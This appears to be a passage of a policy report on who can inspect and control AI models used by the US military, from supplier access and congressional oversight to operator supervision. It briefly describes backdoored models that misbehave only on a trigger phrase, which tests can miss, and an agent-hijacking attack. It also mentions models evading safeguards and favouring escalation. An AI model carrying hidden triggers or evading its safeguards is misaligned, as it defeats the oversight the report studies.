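Little public evidence supports the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Michael's memo did not explain how the company could technically do this, and the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. Ramasamy is not a neutral witness, but the Pentagon and its contractors run the computers, so they could have produced a log if Anthropic had ever connected to a deployed model.

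The Pentagon also kept using Claude during the war with Iran, after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. This suggests that officials did not expect the company to switch it off, though they may have thought that removing it abruptly would be riskier than keeping it.

The Pentagon has a better argument about what Anthropic does before delivery, because a model's behaviour comes from its training, which takes place on the supplier's computers. If the next version of Claude were more cautious about weapons, it might refuse to help the naval agent plan a route through a minefield. The agent would then fail when the crew needed it, even though nobody outside the ship had touched it. A supplier, or one rogue employee, could also train a model to misbehave only when it encounters a particular phrase or place name.

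The D.C. Circuit relied on this point. Anthropic acknowledges that it trains restrictions into Claude. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it cannot avoid the risk by keeping an old version forever.

The Pentagon has some protection against unwanted changes to a deployed model. The model does not change by itself, and a supplier can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so each new version is a complete replacement. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before operational use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. If they don't like the results, they can keep the old version while they look for an alternative.

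Tests are good at finding common refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain type, 3,000 independent test prompts of that type have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But they often miss a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, and running more tests will not help if none of them includes the trigger.

That weakness applies equally to every supplier. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a hearing in Washington in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She was explaining why the Pentagon might reasonably distrust Claude, but the description also fits the models replacing it.

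Signing the contract would not have removed the risk either, because a supplier that intended sabotage would presumably sign anything. The government told the California court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

The remaining difference between suppliers is trust. The Pentagon can reasonably say that although every supplier could build in unwanted behaviour, Anthropic was the one that had refused to support certain lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders who depend on a model. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do. It is a weaker reason to treat an openly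 stated restriction as a form of sabotage, because the customer can plan around it.

The D.C. Circuit's reading could also apply well beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can send out updates or suspend customers who don't pay.

### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes. It listed mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among its red lines, and said laws and policies cited in the contract already restricted both.

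OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on edge nodes. The company would run its own safeguards and could update them. These would include *classifiers*, smaller models that screen prompts and answers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes it, the company can observe and intervene more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. The Pentagon therefore seems willing to accept some live involvement by a supplier it trusts. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI, but the safeguards do face a real difficulty, because a request to summarise one person's movements over the past month looks much the same whether the person is a foreign officer or an American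 citizen. The classifier would need to know who the target is and what legal authority applies, and the prompt may not include that information.

Cleared engineers might know, depending on what the Pentagon lets them see. They would be bound by secrecy, so an engineer who noticed misuse could raise it with cleared colleagues and officials but not with most of the company's staff or the public. The contract extracts OpenAI published do not settle what happens if its engineers and the Pentagon disagree about whether a use is lawful.

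Google reportedly accepted a weaker position. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to let the government use its models in classified work for any lawful purpose. The contract reportedly includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. It also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google would therefore have a say in how the safeguards work, but the government could insist on loosening them.

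In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with a wider group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't compare who reads the prompts or controls the filters under each one. The agreements also don't establish that the models are already in use on those networks, and in September Mazol still described their use there as a plan.

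### A supplier that cannot interfere cannot help much either

Keeping the supplier out protects operations from its interference, but it also removes someone who might notice misuse or a fault.

If an office had broken Anthropic's restrictions by using Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, the monitoring tool might have given the prompts high risk scores, but Anthropic could not have read them. Somebody inside the Pentagon or at one of its contractors would have had to look at the scores and object. Otherwise, Anthropic could have learned of the breach only from a leak, a partner or the press.

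Anthropic could ask questions, but even that caused it trouble. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role, according to media reports. Bot Mutiny says Anthropic placed those reports in the court record. Michael cited an executive's questions about a military operation as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use. Other suppliers may well conclude that it is safer not to ask such questions.

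Faults are harder to find without the supplier because few of them occur at any one military installation. Suppose a model confuses feet with metres once in every 100,000 prompts. A commercial service that handles 100 million prompts a day will produce about 1,000 of these errors daily, and its engineers have a fair chance of spotting the pattern. On a ship that sends 500 prompts a day, the error will occur about once every 200 days. If the watch officer notices it, he will probably just correct the map.

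A supplier that discovers the fault through its commercial customers can still warn the Pentagon and train a better version. But the ship will keep using the faulty version until staff have tested the replacement and carried it aboard.

Limited access could let the supplier see some problems without being able to interfere. Its cleared employees could read the logs inside a secure facility, using accounts that cannot change the model or stop it. The Pentagon could also send the supplier a weekly count of high-risk prompts or failed tasks without sending the prompts themselves. Even a count can be sensitive, because a sudden rise in planning prompts might reveal an operation, so officials would probably have to delay it or make it less precise.

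### When suppliers did restrict a military customer

Companies have cut off military customers, although the clearest cases involve cloud and communications services that the companies themselves ran.

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft opened an inquiry. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

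Smith said the company had not read the customer's data during the inquiry. It examined its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore detect how much its customer used and where, but journalists with inside sources revealed what the recordings were for. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

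The cut-off had a limited effect. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A customer can copy recordings to another company's disks fairly easily, but Unit 8200 could not have taken a supplier's model with it, because it would never have had the weights.

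Ukraine's forces may have had less warning. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered engineers at his company SpaceX to cut Starlink satellite coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022. Soldiers and drones lost contact, according to the report. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without specifying what was wrong, so the details remain in dispute. Starlink is a communications network, but a forward unit that reaches its AI model by satellite depends on both the satellite operator and the model's supplier.

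A supplier can also cut off its customers because a government orders it to. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for users worldwide after an American export order, according to *Anthropic's Fable Shutdown* (2026), a blog post by DoControl, a company that sells data security. The order reportedly required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. An allied headquarters that used either model through Anthropic's own cloud would have lost access to it. If the headquarters had held the weights on its own servers, the model would have kept running, and the order would have affected it only when it needed a new version.

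## Official inspectors, legislatures and allies

If a supplier can't see how a military uses its model, officials who are outside the chain of command and have a legal right to ask are best placed to find out. A strike in Iran shows how hard it can be to get an answer.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times. American investigators said US forces had probably fired the missile, but the Pentagon did not release their findings. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

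No public evidence shows that AI helped select the school. A database entry that still listed the building as part of the base could explain the strike without any AI. To settle the question, an inspector would need to know who or what put the building on the target list, when anyone last checked the entry, whether Maven had ranked or summarised it, and what the approving officer saw on screen.

### The Pentagon's inspector general

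The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but independently of the commanders under review. By law, the office can see the department's records and subpoena documents from contractors. The defense secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, and a review of how Maven handled a target would probably involve both. If the secretary stops an audit, the inspector general must tell Congress.

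In a June 2020 audit of AI projects, the office found that Pentagon offices and contractors did not consistently enforce strong passwords or check their networks for unusual activity. Auditors with ordinary security training can find such problems. To judge whether a model ranked targets badly, they would also need its logs, a copy of the model and someone who knows how to test it.

In May 2026 the inspector general reviewed how the Pentagon was carrying out its policy on civilian harm. According to Military Times, the review found that the Pentagon had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Without central data on civilian harm, an analyst would struggle to compare strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't.

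The inspector general can publish such findings but cannot order the Pentagon to restore the money, and the president can remove the inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, who then held the post, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

### The Government Accountability Office

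GAO works for Congress, so a defense secretary can't cancel its audits. It has a legal right to agency records and can sue for them, with exceptions that include some intelligence activities. The threat of a lawsuit is weak in practice. GAO sued in 2002 for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, lost in the trial court and did not appeal.

In April 2025 GAO published *Defense Command and Control*, a review of the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the armed services and with allies. GAO found that the Pentagon had no overall framework to guide spending on the effort or measure its progress, that offices lacked a proper way to share lessons from their experiments, and that secrecy rules made it harder to share data. These management findings show that the Pentagon could not say how far its spending had improved command and control, but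 not whether any model in the system was accurate.

GAO would need cleared staff, the audit logs and permission to run the models on its own test cases to assess their accuracy. Congress can write such access into law. The Senate's 2027 defense bill, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would have GAO assess changes to American forces in Europe and require the defense secretary to hand over data, decision memos and dissenting views, including classified ones. A similar clause for AI would have to name logs, model versions and test results.

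### Congressional committees

Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and documents, and Congress controls the Pentagon's money. Members may see classified information without a clearance, but their aides need one. Few members or aides could evaluate a model themselves, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

On 12 March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon asking whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the Minab school as a target. The letter had no legal force, and the Democrats, as the minority party, couldn't issue a subpoena on their own. They won both chambers in the November elections, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. From January 2027 they could therefore demand the target record.

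The Pentagon might still refuse. Congress cannot itself enforce a law that the executive disobeys, according to an article in War on the Rocks. It has to withhold money, hold hearings or impeach, and the administration has already refused to follow some directions in the 2026 defence act. Senators have also turned to smaller penalties. Their 2027 bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet certain requirements (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). One section would limit the Air Force secretary's travel money until Congress receives a briefing about a laboratory project.

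### Courts and AI testing institutes

A court can order officials to produce evidence, but only after someone with a legal claim brings a case. Federal judges don't need security clearances, although the lawyers do. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret. Much of the public evidence about who controls Claude on military networks comes from the Anthropic litigation.

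Victims of a strike have much less chance of getting that far. After American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case in 2010, holding that judges could not second-guess the decision to attack. A suit over the Minab school would probably meet the same objection before a judge looked at any records.

AI testing institutes have the technical skill that most other inspectors lack. The main ones in the United States and Britain are the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively. They work mostly through agreements with companies and have no general right to demand access to military systems.

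In July 2025, the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI reported that an attack combining these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent worked about half the time and could give an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. The company fixed the flaws within one business day. Such a test could find a dangerous flaw in a model before the Pentagon installs it, but would not cover the tools, data and memory that an integrator adds later.

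### How secrecy narrows an inspection

To inspect a compartmented programme, an inspector needs both a clearance and a place on that programme's access list. For the most sensitive "waived" programmes, the Pentagon may brief only the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee, and those members can't pass the details to an outside expert.

Suppose an audit office has 200 staff. If half hold a top secret clearance, one in ten of those can test a machine-learning model, and one in ten of that smaller group has access to a given programme, the office has one person who can inspect it. The office could recruit more experts or seek programme access for more of those it has, but both take time, and the Pentagon decides who gets access.

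Supplier trade secrets are another obstacle. A contract may bar the government from giving a model's weights or design documents to outsiders, so an inspector could be allowed to see the target record but not to test the model that ranked the target. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the 2027 bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. The change is meant largely to help troops repair their own equipment, and its effect on AI models is uncertain.

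The record may also not exist. If a command system kept no log of user activity, as the authorising official found with the early NGC2 prototype, inspectors couldn't obtain one even with a clearance or subpoena. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law doesn't specifically require it to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information when she testified to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members. The change to the reporting form would be small, but staff could provide the information only if the strike's records showed which software had been involved.

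Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the same hearing that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from the government. People who speak out risk their careers and sometimes prosecution. The Senate bill would have GAO examine the Pentagon's use of nondisclosure agreements and its whistleblower protections.

### What the law requires and what Congress has proposed

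Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. The 2026 act is law, but the separate House and Senate bills for 2027 are still proposals, as is another Senate bill introduced in October 2026.

| Text | Status | Main provisions on inspecting AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act | Law | A standard way to assess AI models, due June 2027; a senior committee's report on advanced AI, due January 2027; notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its autonomous-weapons policy |
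| House 2027 bill | Proposal; the House passed it on 22 July 2026 | A Pentagon programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
| Senate 2027 bill | Proposal; a committee approved it on 10 June 2026 | Rules for human judgement, monitoring and record-keeping; a central store of incident reports; security standards for agents |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposal from October 2026 | Security and incident reports from large AI contractors |

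The 2026 act requires a team led by the Pentagon's digital and AI office to develop the assessment method and apply it to every major AI system by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The act lets the team choose the standards a model must meet, and it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The naval map agent could fall below that threshold. If 40 people used it on each ship, it would have to be on at least 13 ships to qualify, and the Pentagon would have to count all the copies as one system. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

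The senior committee has no budget or staff of its own. The act required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by the end of June no public document showed that it had. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked in March for a briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues think that steady pressure from even one or two members of Congress could keep the committee from becoming a formality.

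The Senate's 2027 bill would go further by requiring systems to allow human supervision, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The independent test office would check whether the systems worked in realistic conditions, even though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

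Records of this kind could help answer the question about Minab if the rules applied to the software involved. That would depend largely on whether they cover Maven, which recommends options but does not release weapons. "Logic" is also an awkward term for a language model, because its written reasoning may not reflect what led to its recommendation.

The bill would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets. The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and another part would create a department-wide system for using agents "at scale and speed", so the bill is not an attempt to slow military AI in general.

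The House bill would require the Pentagon to update its autonomous-weapons policy within a year and include procedures for identifying who authorised, supervised and could stop a use of force. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the bill's incident programme would cover AI from development to operation. The Senate's incident repository would also include near misses, which could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Neither scheme would catch an error that nobody notices, such as a minelayer that remains labelled as a fishing vessel on the map.

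The two chambers must agree on a single text before any of this can become law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate's vote to start debate on its own, 50 to 46, fell short of the 60 votes required. Negotiators had not yet settled a joint text in mid-November. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to resolve it together with the defence budget. Bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

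### The October bill on frontier models

Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, wrote the October bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

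The companies would tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights and training. They would also disclose cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

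A seven-day deadline would apply to a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model, but the seven days would start only when the company discovered that the problem was *material*. A company that took two months to decide whether a strange result mattered could still meet the deadline. The regulations might close this gap by setting a time limit for the decision.

The sponsors stress different dangers. Banks told Vincent that adversaries were trying to steal the technology and that the Pentagon needed to be able to stop insider threats. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill would help with both, but the Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers than about its own use of their models. A company could report faults it finds elsewhere, such as among its commercial customers, but not failures on a classified network it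 cannot see.

Parts of the proposal may become law without a separate vote, because the Senate's 2027 defence bill contains a section on insider-threat reporting by large AI contractors. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes Banks's reporting rule as part of that bill.

### Whether inspection slows fielding

Hegseth made the Pentagon's case for speed in a strategy memo of 9 January 2026. As quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This argument deserves weight in a war, because if a better system would help crews spot incoming missiles, every month of review leaves them with the worse one. Officials also fear that an opponent who accepts more risk will make decisions faster.

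Supporters of more oversight reply that a bad system can also do harm quickly. Vincent cites research suggesting that AI models in military decision roles tend to favour escalation when time is short. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for rules in the 2027 defence act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations.

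Speed is a stronger argument against checks that must finish before troops can use a system than against later inspection, since auditing last year's logs does not delay a release. Later inspection has other drawbacks, though most do not affect the fielding schedule. Engineers must build in logging from the start, secrets may leak through the extra readers, and officers who expect a review may become too cautious.

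Oversight can also fail because it is slow. The 2026 act gives the Pentagon about two years to assess its major AI systems, and suppliers will have replaced many of the models by then. In June 2026, by contrast, President Trump gave officials 120 days to revise procurement so that they could bring in new models rapidly. To keep up, inspectors would need standing access to each new version rather than a single large review.

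### British and European rules

Britain relies mainly on the Ministry of Defence's own rules. Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, requires teams to assess and manage the risks of an AI system throughout its life. It also requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The rules cover AI more specifically than ordinary security approval does, but the ministry writes and applies them and can change them.

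In Britain, outside checks come from Parliament and its auditors. The National Audit Office has a statutory right to the documents it needs. It could examine whether an AI command system was worth the money, but the law bars it from questioning the merits of a policy, such as the decision to have the system at all. Parliamentary committees can call for evidence, although ministers can withhold classified material. A House of Lords committee that studied AI in weapon systems in 2023 told the government that Parliament could scrutinise the subject only if ministers gave it enough information.

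The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a police force later uses a military system to search for a suspect, that use comes under the Act. Suppliers of general-purpose models on the European market have duties under the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate those models. The office could therefore examine the civilian version of a model that an army uses, but the Act gives it no power to inspect the army's installation, and each member state decides who may do that.

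### What an ally can inspect

An ally that buys a command system gets only the access its contract grants, which may be much less than the seller has. The F-35 fighter is a well-documented precedent. In 2009 American officials said that no partner country would receive the jet's source code, not even Britain, which had helped pay for its development. British and Australian staff work at a laboratory in Florida, where they prepare the data files that help the jet recognise threats. They can change these files but cannot examine all the software that uses them.

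A country that buys an AI system and runs it on its own servers can keep the logs and test the system on recorded cases, if the contract allows it. If the seller hosts the software, the buyer may see only its outputs.

An ally that only receives the results has even less access. Suppose the American naval agent sends its map to a Norwegian frigate in the same task group. The Norwegian crew sees the label "probable fishing vessel" but isn't told that cloud blocked the aircraft's view. They could ask the American ship for the evidence, but some of it may come from intelligence that the Americans can't release to Norway. In that case, the crew has to trust the label or send its own helicopter to look.

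This can leave an ally with a legal duty it cannot fully carry out. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful, including one they buy. Britain and Norway have joined the protocol, but the United States has not. Lawyers disagree about whether the requirement covers software that only recommends or maps targets, but a country that chooses to review such software would need more information than a sales demonstration provides.

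NATO has few inspectors of its own for such a system. The International Board of Auditors for NATO examines the alliance's spending and performance, and a Data and AI Review Board advises on responsible use. Neither is a technical inspectorate with a general right to inspect a supplier's model. NATO may have obtained testing rights when it bought Maven, but it has not published the contract.

No international body has a general right to inspect military AI systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect declared nuclear material, and parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspected site. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without creating similar inspection powers. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI excludes national defence.

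An agreement to inspect would also be hard to carry out. Inspectors can weigh uranium and take samples from a chemical plant, but a government could show them one version of a model and run another. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions provides for a fact-finding commission on serious violations of the laws of war, which could ask how a target was chosen. The commission needs the consent of the states involved, and it has investigated only once, in 2017, after an explosion hit a monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine.

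## Whether people can supervise at operational speed

Official promises of human control depend mostly on the operator, who sees the system's recommendation before a strike, while inspectors and committees usually arrive afterward. To stop a mistake, the operator has to notice the output, understand it, check it against other evidence, and intervene before it takes effect.

### Where each step fails

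A watch officer relying on the naval agent's map first has to notice the label "probable fishing vessel" among perhaps hundreds of others. Noticing it is harder if the agent is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a research review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people over-relied on automation significantly more often when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

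A more accurate agent can still be safer overall, even if officers check its work less carefully. Suppose one agent gets 5 percent of its labels wrong and officers catch 60 percent of those errors, so 2 percent of labels stay wrong. A better agent gets 1 percent wrong, but the officers checking it have relaxed and catch only 20 percent of the errors, which leaves 0.8 percent. That is an improvement, but twice the 0.4 percent a planner would expect if officers had stayed as alert as before.

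Software can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice to make, a problem War on the Rocks (2026) calls the "triage trap". This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but relies too much on the one the software recommends. The article blames institutions more than software, because doctrine and command climate determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as a delay.

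To understand the label, the officer needs a fair idea of how the agent works and where it tends to go wrong, and that idea goes out of date as the agent accumulates memory. On-screen explanations help in some experiments, but Richard and colleagues cite others in which explanations made people rely on a system even more, sometimes by making its answer seem more plausible. A note that the match was based on length alone would help the officer, but a fluent paragraph about fishing in the area might make things worse.

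To judge the label, the officer needs evidence that the agent has not already used. If he opens the allied report, he will find a fishing vessel of about the right length, which is why the agent chose the label. A helicopter crew looking at the ship could tell him if the label is wrong.

Intervening takes authority and time. Richard and colleagues report that, in studies of people supervising several vehicles or robots, the time available is one of the best predictors of a successful takeover and often matters more than experience. People who have only been monitoring also notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening. If a route planner uses the naval agent's label within seconds and sends a supply ship past the minelayer, an officer who corrects the map two minutes later must also know to change the route.

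### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had to take the same four steps as the watch officer in much less time, although the Patriot was not an AI agent.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence summary quoted by The Register (2004). In the other case, the US Navy pilot Nathan White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

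The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defense secretary, investigated how the Patriot had performed. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses:

- The system for telling friend from foe, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, worked very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this.
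- Air defence units did not reliably share what their radars saw, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had faded.

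The main failure was therefore probably at the third step. The crews could see the track and knew what its label meant, but the two best sources of contrary evidence, the radio reply and other units' radars, were unreliable or missing.

The error rate was low per sortie but high per engagement. Patriots fired on two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, so two of the 11 targets described in the board's summary were friendly. An operator could have correctly believed that the software almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still have trusted its missile warnings far too much.

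The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. The drawback is that the automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, in which a slow crew could let a warhead through. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable.

Human judgement can also make things worse. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

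### How far people defer to AI advice

Newer experiments suggest that military users do not automatically defer to AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky also describes the research in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

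Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. It disappeared when participants had more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the strongest recent evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. A lower approval rate also doesn't prove better judgement, because people who distrust a system may reject its good recommendations along with its bad ones. For the same reason, it is hard to say whether the extra information helped people recognise sound strikes or only made them more likely to approve any strike. An experiment also can't easily reproduce the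 experience of reviewing the hundredth recommendation of a night shift after the previous 99 looked fine.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets, rather than serving operators, at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail of a partly hidden aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

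Cadets changed their answer in 14 percent of the trials with advice. Young civilians with some university education changed theirs in 23 percent, based on 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries. These percentages combine good and bad advice from both kinds of adviser, so they do not measure automation bias on their own. Defense One (2026) reports that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust the AI when it was wrong.

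The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure, they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 percent, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. If task skill protects people from bad advice, officers who stop identifying aircraft themselves because software does it may gradually lose that protection, much as the Patriot officers lost some of their tracking skills.

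### The Air Force's battle-planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The trials used serving military personnel, so they were more realistic than the cadet experiment, but they mainly tested how well AI could plan rather than how well people could supervise it.

In the second trial, held in July, participants matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would need expertise to catch them.

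The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was about as accurate as people. It also says one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. Both accounts can be right if the human plans were often flawed too. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, so the error rate is weak evidence of what a mature product could do.

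The volume of output is a more lasting problem. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. Staff would probably look only at the few plans the software ranked highest, so its ranking would largely determine which one they chose, as in the triage trap.

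The Air Force's third trial, in September, included Canadian and British personnel as well as Americans. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's were viable.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the usual data, and the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so its software could read it.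 Controllers also had to add the effects of weather by hand, although weather had caused the kind of error Claude described. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

Even so, people who produce a viable plan only half the time may struggle to recognise the 3 percent of machine plans that are not viable. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, so they could be better reviewers than their own planning suggests. But if they rejected a tenth of the machine plans at random, about 97 percent of the rejected plans would be viable.

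The published results do not include how often operators caught a flawed AI plan, which is the figure needed to judge whether people can supervise at operational speed. They do indicate that operators came to trust the tools more. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her trust seems justified as long as someone still works on the remaining 20 percent.

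### One target every 86 seconds

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, ten times what had been possible before, according to CSIS. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, which seems to leave people little time to consider each one.

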